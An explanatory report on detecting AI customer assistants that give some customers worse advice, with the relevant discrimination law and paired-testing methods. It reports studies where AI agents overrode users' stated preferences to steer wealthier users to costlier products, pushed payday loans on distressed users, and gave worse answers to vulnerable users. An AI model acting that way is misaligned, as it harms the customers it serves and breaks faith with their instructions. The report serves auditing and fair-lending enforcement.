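# Detecting When an AI Assistant Gives Some Customers Worse Advice

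## How an assistant can serve some customers worse than others

Banks, insurers and hospitals increasingly let customers ask questions of an AI assistant, which uses a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) to reply in ordinary language. An assistant can answer everyone promptly and politely and still give some people worse advice than others. Auditors, regulators and plaintiffs can almost never detect this from a single conversation.

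Suppose Claire and Rosa each ask a mortgage lender's assistant how much house they can afford. They have the same income, savings, debts and credit score, and neither has owned a home. Both get the same sound estimate, but only Claire's answer mentions that the lender has a programme for first-time buyers with an interest rate half a percentage point lower. If Rosa borrows $250,000 over thirty years at 6.5% because she doesn't know she could get 6.0%, she will pay about $81 more a month, or roughly $29,000 more if she keeps the loan to the end.

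Rosa has no way to notice. Everything she read was true, and she has not applied for anything, so she has had no rejection to question. Claire assumes that everybody hears about the programme. Even if the two compared screens, they could not tell whether the difference was a pattern or chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently if asked twice. The lender may not notice either, because an employee who read the two transcripts a week apart would probably pass both.

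### Who asks, and whom they ask

By OpenAI's own counts, more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and financial planning (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026), and more than 300 million people a week use it for health (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup finding that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used an AI tool. Gallup polled 5,075 adults in March and April, according to *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026). That headline omits that the figure covers only adults who had sought guidance. Three-quarters of adults had, so the share of all adults is nearer 14%. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de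 Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys that put use at around half of adults in the United States and Britain. The surveys probably count different things as guidance, but even 14% of US adults is more than 30 million people.

Estimates of health use are more consistent. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance.

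Some of the heaviest users belong to groups protected by discrimination law or have few other sources of advice. In the Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Hispanic adults and 35% of Black adults used chatbots for health, compared with 29% of white adults. Kemp reported that among people seeking guidance, 21% of those Gallup classed as financially stressed used AI, compared with 15% of those it classed as fulfilled. Only 14% of the stressed group had seen a professional adviser, compared with 60% of the fulfilled group. A customer with an adviser may hear about the cheaper loan even if the assistant doesn't mention it.

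Most people in these figures use general-purpose chatbots, but companies now offer their own assistants, often inside ChatGPT. Newrez (2026), a large US mortgage lender, launched one that answers from its own underwriting guidelines. NatWest Group, a British bank, has an app that calculates how much a person could borrow. *Liberty Mutual launches carrier-backed conversational AI auto insurance quoting app in ChatGPT* (Wells, 2026) describes a service that gives drivers in seven US states a car insurance quote after a short series of questions. GEICO, another US insurer, runs a virtual assistant for its customers.

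Hospitals even use AI assistants in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut put a chatbot called PatientGPT into its patient portal in March 2026. The chatbot reads the patient's medical record, answers questions and can route the patient to a virtual visit, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported that a pilot had cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

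### The parts of a deployed assistant

An assistant is built on a model, which often comes from another company. The deployer (the lender, insurer or hospital that offers the assistant) adds written instructions, a store of documents, the customer's account data, tools such as a loan calculator, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. At each turn, software gathers the relevant pieces into one long text, and the model writes its reply by continuing that text. Any difference between Claire's text and Rosa's can therefore change the reply, and any of these six parts, including the model, could cause the sentence about the cheaper programme to be left out.

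The model itself could give some customers worse advice if its output shifts with who the customer appears to be. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) tested this by signalling a user's identity through explicit statements, names and invented chat histories. It reports that non-binary personas got less accurate answers than male ones on two of the tasks. The models also more often advised non-binary personas to seek medical help and more often told them they could receive government benefits.

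A deployer's instructions can be the same for every customer and still harm only a few. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested assistants that were nudged towards sponsored products. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, recommended a payday lender, which offers very expensive short-term credit, to a user in financial distress in 100 out of 100 trials. A financially comfortable customer would never receive that recommendation. A milder instruction, to mention the first-time buyers' programme "where relevant", would explain Rosa's case, because it leaves the model to guess which customers the programme is relevant to.

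Document search can also put some customers at a disadvantage, because the model usually receives only the passages that the search matched to the question. If Claire writes "first-time buyer" and Rosa writes "we never had our own house before", the search may find the programme's page only for Claire. GEICO's help page advises customers to be short and direct, and gives "Need an ID card" as a better phrasing than "I need something to show I have insurance".

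Access to a customer's account data can greatly change an assistant's answer. OpenAI published two replies to the same request for help with saving a little more. ChatGPT gave general tips when it had no access to the user's accounts, and a plan worth about $705 a month, broken down by the user's own spending on dining, shopping and transport, when it did. Someone who is paid in cash, or whose bank does not connect, gets advice closer to the general tips.

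More data about a customer can also lead to worse advice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports 325,000 experiments on personal AI agents, assistants that act on a user's behalf, with 13 models in three consumer domains. The agents inferred the user's wealth from context without being told to, and adjusted their recommendations accordingly. In most cases they overrode the user's preferences and recommended more expensive products to wealthier users. Masking single attributes did not solve the problem, because the remaining context still revealed the user's wealth.

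An assistant with memory can carry details between conversations, so it may still have a customer's remark about a divorce or a disability when they ask about a mortgage months later. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models with a user profile in memory. Performance on tests of emotional understanding changed significantly in 11 of 15 models, nearly always for the worse, and answers changed more often for disadvantaged profiles. Loan advice is a different task from emotional understanding, but remembered details enter the answer in the same way.

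An assistant can serve some customers worse even when it uses a calculator that returns the same result for the same inputs, because the model chooses the inputs. If it leaves out Rosa's overtime pay, a borrowing calculator like the one NatWest Group connects to ChatGPT will return a lower limit, even though the arithmetic is correct. A tool may also introduce a difference of its own. The Liberty Mutual app draws on the company's rating engine, as Wells noted, and insurers build rating engines to charge different people different prices.

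### What makes advice worse

"Worse" needs breaking down before anybody can measure it. Six components cover most of what a customer can lose.

| Component | What to ask of the answer | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the facts and figures right? | The assistant understates what Rosa can borrow |
| Completeness | Does it contain what the customer needs in order to act? | It gives a monthly payment without property tax |
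| Options mentioned | Which products or courses of action appear? | It leaves out the first-time buyers' programme |
| Urgency | How soon does it tell the customer to act? | It suggests a routine appointment to a patient who needs an ambulance |
| Cost | What does the customer lose by following it? | Rosa pays $29,000 more over thirty years |
| Tone | How confident, warm or discouraging is the wording? | It hedges every suggestion to one customer and is plain with another |

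Correctness is the easiest to score. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) describes a simple method of placing a short biography of the user before a multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, command of English or country of origin, and looking for questions that a model answers correctly for some users and wrongly for others. But real customers seldom ask multiple-choice questions, and Rosa's answer would be scored as fully correct.

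Measuring how much money worse advice costs customers comes closest to what they care about, but it takes more work. Choukhmane and colleagues had members of the public write requests for financial advice, used a second language model to turn the replies into numbers (how much to save, what share to put in stocks), and simulated people who followed the advice year after year. Replies to men's requests led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than replies to women's. A difference that looks trivial in one answer can compound over a working life.

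The components can also conflict. More frequent advice to see a doctor, as in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, serves someone who is seriously ill better, but leaves someone who is not with a wasted day and a bill. An auditor has to decide beforehand, for each case, which direction counts as worse.

### Refusal and tailoring

Refusing to answer is a separate failure from answering badly, and it is easier to notice because the customer knows they were turned away. An auditor who counts refusals learns little about the quality of the answers customers do receive. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on 30 career questions under eight combinations of age, sex and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words ("might", "could") towards younger men. An audit that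 counted only refusals would have missed this difference. Both models are now old, and the study measured wording, not what anyone did with the advice.

Tailoring is harder to distinguish from bias, because good advisers also treat different people differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses "personalization" for a model's adaptation to users within a group and "bias" for differences between groups where demographics should not affect the outcome. The difficulty is deciding when they should not. A workable test is whether learning the trait would change the answer of a competent adviser who already knew everything else the customer had disclosed. The auditor needs to decide this using an outside standard, such as a product's eligibility rules or a clinical guideline, before reading any of the assistant's answers.

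Suppose two homeowners, aged 40 and 70, ask an assistant how to borrow against their houses. The assistant should mention a reverse mortgage only to the 70-year-old, because the 40-year-old is too young to get one. This loan usually falls due when the owner sells, moves out or dies. But if the 70-year-old also qualifies for an ordinary home-equity loan and the assistant leaves it out, the 70-year-old gets worse service. An answer that mentions both loans but puts the reverse mortgage first is harder to judge. Whether that order is tailoring depends on which loan costs the owner less, which age alone does not determine.

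Insurance is more complicated because the price itself may lawfully differ between customers. For example, a rating engine might quote a 20-year-old far more than a 45-year-old with the same car and an equally clean driving record, and the assistant might then suggest minimum cover to the younger driver and full cover to the older one. This can be defended, since minimum cover may be all the younger driver can afford at the higher price, but the assistant is guessing the driver's budget from their age. It could tailor its advice without guessing by showing each driver their own prices for both levels of cover.

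In triage, a patient's sex sometimes changes the correct advice and sometimes doesn't. A man and a woman with a deep cut on the hand need the same advice. Sudden, severe pain low in the abdomen may be an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb) in a woman or a twisted testicle in a young man, so the assistant should ask them different follow-up questions. It should treat both cases as equally urgent, because both conditions are emergencies. Sending the man to hospital and telling the woman to rest would be undertriage, which means assigning a patient less urgency than the condition warrants. An auditor who required identical text would wrongly flag the difference in questions, while one who accepted any difference related to sex would miss the dangerous difference in urgency.

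### Discrimination, and worse service that the law may not reach

Protected characteristics are the traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of such a trait. If Rosa's answer leaves out the cheaper programme because her name suggests a particular ethnic origin, that is disparate treatment in the ordinary sense of the term. Choukhmane and colleagues documented something close to it for sex: the model recommended a larger share of stocks when an otherwise identical request was labelled as coming from a man. This is a supply-side difference, because it does not come from how customers ask. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

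Disparate impact does not require such a link to the person. It occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose the lender's assistant mentions the programme only when a customer types "first-time buyer", and recent immigrants use that phrase less often. The same rule applies to everyone but disadvantages recent immigrants more, so whether it counts as disparate impact depends on whether the lender has a good enough reason for it. Statutes differ in which of the two kinds of discrimination they cover and what proof they require.

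Plenty of worse service may fall outside both. Wealth is not usually a protected characteristic, so the steering in *Et Tu, Brute?*, where richer users got the more expensive products, might break no discrimination law. Language is a less clear case, because it often goes with national origin. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests at different levels of English fluency and ran them through 34 openly downloadable models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent.

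The quality of advice can also depend on the customer's subscription. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users also had GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company called its strongest model yet for health. OpenAI reported that on its personal finance benchmark, the model for its top tier scored 82.5 out of 100 and the default model scored 79. That difference probably matters less than the ability to connect a bank account, which only paying users had as of June 2026, so a free user who asked how to save more got general tips.

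## What the law requires a claimant to prove

Whether Rosa has a legal claim depends on why the assistant left out the sentence about the cheaper loan, whether she had applied for a loan when she asked, and which statute covers the company. The United States has separate laws for credit, housing, insurance and health care, but no general law against giving some customers worse advice. In 2026, federal agencies abandoned one of the two main ways of proving discrimination in credit.

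### Disparate treatment

A claimant who alleges disparate treatment sometimes has direct evidence, such as an instruction not to mention a product to older customers. When she doesn't, US courts generally follow three steps from an employment case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The claimant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she qualified for what she wanted, and that the company treated similar people outside the group better. The company must then offer a legitimate reason for the difference. Finally, the claimant must show that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

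An incomplete answer can count as discrimination when other customers get a fuller one. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars discrimination by lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* gives two examples of disparate treatment that resemble Rosa's case. In one, a lender gives men more comprehensive information than similarly situated women. In the other, a lender tells minority applicants only about "subprime" and similar mortgages but tells other applicants about a wider variety.

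A paired test suits this kind of claim. It compares two approaches to the same provider that match in everything relevant except one trait. Suppose an auditor sends the lender's assistant the same question 500 times as Claire and 500 times as Rosa, and the assistant mentions the cheaper programme in 90% of its answers to Claire and 70% of its answers to Rosa. The lender cannot attribute the gap to income or credit history, because the auditor made them identical, and a gap that large over so many repetitions is very unlikely to be chance. The lender would need some other explanation, and it is hard to think of a legitimate one.

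### Whether a change of name can show intent

The Supreme Court has said that disparate treatment requires a "discriminatory intent or motive". A language model has no motive in the ordinary sense, and the lender's staff may never have thought about how the model responds to names.

A claimant could argue that she only needs to show that the trait caused the worse treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that sex is a cause of a dismissal if changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's decision. A test that changes only the customer's name applies the same reasoning to an assistant. The CFPB commentary also supports her, because it treats disparate treatment as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". Federal agencies took the same position in a 1994 joint policy statement, which National Mortgage Professional's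 *Disparate Treatment* summarises. The defendant would be the lender, which chose the model and offered the assistant to customers.

The lender could reply that it gave everyone the same model and instructions, so any effect of names is the unintended result of a neutral practice. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which rewrote parts of the regulation, strengthens this defence. Its new commentary permits neutral criteria unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people with a protected characteristic. A name can also suggest class, age or recent immigration as well as race, so a changed answer does not by itself show which trait the model responded to. In a 2024 ruling on Workday's hiring software, a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim proceed.

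The claimant's case is stronger if the customer stated the trait outright, since "I am a woman" is not a neutral criterion, or if the lender had seen test results showing the gap and changed nothing. In a passage on punitive damages, the CFPB described even reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behaviour. But knowledge alone may not be enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that lawmakers who could foresee that a policy would disadvantage women did not necessarily intend that result.

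Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. A difference in treatment caused by a customer's name alone is probably enough to make a lender explain itself. The outcome may then depend on what the lender's own documents show that it knew.

### Disparate impact

In a disparate-impact claim, the claimant must show that a specific policy disproportionately harms a protected group, but doesn't have to prove that the company intended to discriminate. The company can respond that the policy serves a legitimate need. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would meet that need with less harm.

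Swapping names does little to prove this claim, because the harm comes from applying the same rule to people who differ. To test the assistant that responds only to the phrase "first-time buyer", an auditor would need to collect questions written by recent immigrants and by other customers, all eligible for the programme, and compare how often the assistant mentions it to each group.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that a claim based on a statistical gap between groups fails unless the claimant can point to a policy that causes it. An auditor can look for that policy in an AI assistant by changing one instruction or search setting and running the same questions again. If the gap closes, the auditor has found the policy responsible. If the answers also remain accurate and the cost does not rise, the changed setting is the less harmful alternative.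 Only someone with access to the assistant's settings can run this experiment.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed it in the rule published on 22 April 2026 and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for it. The change took effect on 21 July.

The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act largely because that Act refers to the consequences of an action as well as to motive. ECOA has no such language. The effects test had instead rested on congressional committee reports, including one from 1976 in which a Senate committee said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB also argued that lenders who fear disparate-impact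 claims may avoid useful innovations or balance their results by race, which could violate the constitutional right to equal protection.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics pointed out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation "was intentional" when setting punitive damages, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional. The CFPB replied that the phrase could distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and merely knowing conduct. Critics also argued that Congress had amended ECOA without rejecting the court decisions that accepted the effects test. The CFPB answered that only two appeals courts had accepted the test, with little analysis, and that two others had assumed without deciding that it applied.

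Opponents said that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB said that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would extend credit to more people, but that either way the choice belonged to Congress. The argument from wording is serious because the Supreme Court gives wording so much weight, but the 1976 report is awkward for the CFPB because it names the Court's main disparate-impact case as a guide to applying the Act.

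Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first began in federal court in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. Its plaintiffs are two non-profits that promote fair access to housing and credit and two companies that sell fair-lending analysis (Mayer Brown, 2026). They argue that Congress intended ECOA to cover disparate impact. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also allege that the CFPB exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, and that the appointment of its acting director was invalid.

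The civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes a lawyer on the plaintiffs' side who argues that credit discrimination persists in "new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced financial products.

### The FTC's decision and the claims that remain

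The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, followed the CFPB on 7 August 2026. It announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims in any context. It cited its own reading of ECOA, a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that reached the same conclusion, and a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. It also argued that disparate-impact theory gives enforcers too much discretion because almost every policy affects some groups differently. It will still bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA.

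Free Press's *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* calls disparate impact a key tool against policies that look neutral but discriminate in effect. The FTC argues that courts don't need disparate impact to uncover discrimination hidden behind a neutral policy. That argument is stronger for a lender that hides its motive than for one whose assistant disadvantages customers unintentionally.

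The agencies changed their policies, but the statute, ECOA, has not changed. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to an agency's view, so a private claimant can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, though she would now be arguing against the regulation.

Because Rosa wants a mortgage, she has a better option in the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and no agency can overrule that decision. Many state fair-lending laws also still allow these claims (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Someone asking about a credit card or a car loan has only ECOA and state law. The Fair Housing Act also lists disability as a protected characteristic, which ECOA does not.

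### Customers who have only enquired

ECOA protects an "applicant", but most people who chat with a lender's assistant have not applied for anything. Regulation B partly fills this gap by prohibiting statements that discourage prospective applicants.

In 2020, the CFPB sued Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage lender, accusing it of discouraging Black people in the Chicago area from applying. A district court dismissed the case because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act uses the word "applicant" 26 times and does not discuss conduct before an application, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Seventh Circuit Reverses District Court Decision, Expands ECOA to Include Prospective Applicants* (2024). The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reversed that decision in July 2024. It held that Congress had given the CFPB broad power to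 make rules that prevent lenders from evading the Act, and that its ban on discouraging prospective applicants was a proper use of that power.

*Townstone* therefore protects people who have only enquired, but mainly through the regulation, and in 2026 the CFPB used the same power to narrow it. The old version banned statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying on a prohibited basis, and its commentary extended to "acts or practices". Under the new version, a claimant has to show four things:

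- The lender made a statement in words or images.
- It directed the statement at applicants or prospective applicants.
- The statement would make a reasonable person believe that the lender would refuse them, or give them worse terms, because of a protected characteristic.
- The lender knew or should have known this.

An assistant's reply to a customer easily meets the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet because most bad advice gives the customer no hint that a protected characteristic influenced it. The table applies the new wording to some answers an assistant might give before an application.

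| The assistant's answer | Likely result under the discouragement rule |
|---|---|
| It tells a retired customer not to bother applying | Prohibited. The commentary gives almost exactly this example |
| It tells a customer that people of her national origin get worse terms from this lender | Prohibited, if the lender knew or should have known |
| It tells Claire about the cheaper programme and not Rosa | Probably allowed. Rosa has read nothing that would make her expect worse terms |
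| It urges Claire to apply and answers Rosa neutrally | Probably allowed. Encouraging one group does not count as discouraging another |
| It sends Claire to the application form and Rosa to a financial literacy course | Probably allowed. The commentary permits statements that encourage financial literacy |

The fourth condition could also protect a lender that never reads the assistant's answers, at least at first. After complaints, or a test that produced such an answer, the lender would find it hard to argue that it could not have known. The CFPB acknowledged that, because of the change, some people may apply less or not hear about every lender's products.

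Rosa would be better off if she counted as an applicant, because the general ban on disparate treatment covers all dealings between an applicant and a lender. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, an enquiry becomes an application when the lender evaluates information about the consumer, decides to decline and tells the consumer so. This depends on how the lender responds, not on what the consumer asked. An assistant that explains interest rates and deposit rules has only answered an enquiry, but one that considers a customer's income and tells her she doesn't qualify has probably turned the chat into an application.

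Rosa received an encouraging estimate, so she probably remained an enquirer. If she later applied, she could argue that the earlier chat was part of the same transaction. The commentary's example about subprime mortgages supports this argument because it concerns applicants who "request information". But ECOA gives the right to sue to an "aggrieved applicant", so if she never applies, she may need a federal regulator or a state attorney general to bring the case.

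The bans on discrimination and discouragement also apply to businesses that only refer applicants to lenders or select lenders for them. Both bans could therefore cover a loan-comparison assistant.

### Insurance

Insurance is mainly a matter of state law. States typically prohibit "unfair discrimination" in insurance, which means giving different rates or benefits to people who present essentially the same risk. A claimant must show that the two customers' risks were essentially the same, but may not need to show that race or sex played any part. These laws mostly concern prices and policy terms, so an assistant that quotes the right price but recommends too little cover may not break them. An auditor should therefore record the policy and price each tester ends up with, as well as the advice.

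Home insurance may also fall under the Fair Housing Act, although the Act does not mention it. In *NAACP v. American Family* (1992), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a buyer who cannot insure a house cannot get a mortgage on it, so discriminatory insurance can make housing unavailable. The Fourth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in 1984. Where the Act applies, a claimant can argue disparate treatment, disparate impact or both. But Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Act, among the agencies that have moved against disparate impact.

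A 2021 Colorado law goes further than most states' laws in restricting how insurers use outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. An insurer breaks the law if using these tools produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group, beyond what the underlying insurance practice, such as predicting losses, can reasonably explain. The law covers marketing as well as underwriting and pricing, so it could apply to an assistant's recommendations. The state's regulations on governance and documentation started with life insurers in 2023 and expanded to car and health insurers in 2025. A 2023 draft regulation on statistical testing would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then look for racial gaps in approvals and prices.

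New York's insurance regulator issued guidance in 2024 that closely follows the steps of a disparate-impact claim. Under the guidance, insurers should check whether an AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, whether there is a legitimate explanation, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, so it matters most for an assistant that collects customers' answers for use in a quote.

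Colorado also passed a broader AI Act in 2024, covering lenders and hospitals as well as insurers. The act left enforcement to the state attorney general, and legislators postponed it before it took effect.

### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. A 2024 rule applied this to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the case did not concern the provision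 on tools.

An assistant that helps decide how soon a nurse sees a patient probably counts as such a tool, but it is less clear whether one that only explains test results does. It is also unclear how the duty to identify inputs applies to a language model, which has no separate field for sex or race but can pick up either from the medical record or the patient's own words.

Under the rule, a regulator can question a hospital's efforts if the hospital never checked whether its assistant rates equally urgent symptoms the same in men and women. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the assistant injured anyone. Testing the assistant on paired clinical cases would show what a check could have found.

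Private claimants face more obstacles. Section 1557 borrows its enforcement from older civil rights laws. One of those laws covers race, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Courts have disagreed about how far that limit applies to Section 1557 claims. Disability claims can be easier, because *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) focused on whether disabled people have meaningful access to a benefit. A patient whose disability makes the assistant unusable might succeed without proving that anyone meant to exclude her.

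### Claims that need no protected characteristic

Some claims require no comparison between groups. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, and against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC no longer accepts discrimination as a type of unfairness, but an assistant that steers every customer towards needlessly expensive loans could still be unfair or deceptive. Only the FTC can enforce this federal law, though most states have similar laws that let consumers sue. These laws may be the best option for the wealthier users whom the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* steered towards costlier products.

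Some financial firms also owe customers suitable advice. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and many states have similar rules for annuities. An auditor can compare each recommendation with the customer's stated needs. These rules would not help Rosa much, because an ordinary mortgage lender generally owes borrowers no such duty.

To prove negligence, a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and a loss that the breach caused. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a triage assistant told a patient to rest during an emergency, one saved conversation and the medical record could be the patient's main evidence. A pattern across hundreds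 of tests would help show that the hospital should have known about the problem.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act classes three relevant uses as high-risk: assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Companies that build such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep logs. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. An assistant that scores borrowers is high-risk, but one that only explains mortgages probably isn't. Older EU directives ban direct and indirect discrimination by race and sex in the supply of goods and services, with exceptions.

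Britain relies mainly on existing law. The Equality Act 2010 bans both direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. Once a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the company has to show that it did not discriminate.

The Consumer Duty also requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups get worse ones. Rosa's case would be simpler in Britain, because the Equality Act protects people who are still seeking a service, and providing a service at a lower quality than the public normally gets counts as refusing it.

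## Paired tests with human testers

Investigators ran paired tests on landlords and lenders long before companies gave customers AI assistants. By the 1960s, American fair housing groups were sending a Black tester and a white tester (people who pose as customers to gather evidence of discrimination) to ask the same landlord about the same flat. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran its first national study in 1977, with more than 3,000 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

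HUD's 2012 study found treatment much like Rosa's. Estate agents were as willing to meet Black home buyers as equally qualified white ones, and nearly always told them about at least one home, but mentioned 17% fewer homes to them than to the white buyers. Anyone who counted only appointments would have reported equal treatment. A smaller HUD study of mortgage lenders, *All Other Things Being Equal* (2002), found that lenders in Chicago mentioned fewer loan products to Black and Hispanic enquirers than to white ones.

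### How a paired test works

Suppose a fair housing group wants to know whether a lender's staff tell Black and white prospective borrowers about the same loans. It writes two financial profiles that match in everything a loan officer might reasonably consider, such as income, savings, debts and credit score. Some groups give slightly better finances to the tester they expect the lender to treat worse, so that the lender cannot blame weaker qualifications for any worse treatment.

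The group then recruits pairs of testers of similar age, dress and manner, and trains them to tell the same story, ask the same questions and volunteer nothing else. It sends both members of a pair to the same branch, ideally to the same loan officer, a few days apart, and varies which one goes first. Neither tester learns what the other heard. Each fills in a standard form soon after the visit, and someone who made neither visit compares the forms.

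A single pair is rarely conclusive, since the officer may just have been busier on one of the two days. Suppose the group runs 100 pairs. In 50 of them both testers hear about a cheaper programme, and in 18 neither does. In 20 only the white tester hears about it, and in 12 only the Black tester does. Researchers usually report the net figure, 20 minus 12, or 8 points. The group shouldn't report that the lender discriminated in 20% of tests, because the 12 pairs that went the other way suggest that officers also vary for reasons unrelated to race. Even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. If coin tosses had decided the 32 unequal pairs, the white testers would have come out at least this far ahead about 11% of the time.

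### Visits and letters

An in-person test captures a whole conversation, including what the officer volunteers. But it takes hours of two people's time, and the testers never match exactly. A correspondence test replaces the testers with letters, CVs or e-mails that differ only in the sender's name or another written cue. Researchers can send thousands of these, though they often learn only whether the recipient replied.

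The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs and randomly assigned each one a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

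That study measured discrimination across two cities' job markets but provided little evidence about any one employer. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, with up to 1,000 sent to each. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected no more than about 5% of those findings to be false. They found no significant gap between men and women on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

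Both results matter when testing a single lender's assistant, because an average across many companies can hide a large gap at one of them, and identifying such a company took hundreds of applications.

### The BancorpSouth case

The closest precedent for a claim about worse advice is a case against BancorpSouth, a regional bank based in Mississippi. Mondaq's *CFPB Relies on Mystery Shoppers in BancorpSouth Mortgage Discrimination Settlement* reports that the CFPB began investigating the bank in 2013 after complaints. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Reach Settlement with BancorpSouth Bank* says that the CFPB sent Black and white testers to six branches in Mississippi, Tennessee and Alabama that year. The CFPB had never before used testers to support an allegation of discrimination.

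The two agencies described the tests in the Department of Justice's *Complaint* of June 2016. The testers in each pair visited the same branch within ten days of each other, posed as first-time buyers and asked the same loan officer what they could borrow. Each Black tester had a slightly higher income and credit score, less debt and more money for a down payment than the white tester. The *Complaint* describes the loan officers' answers at four branches.

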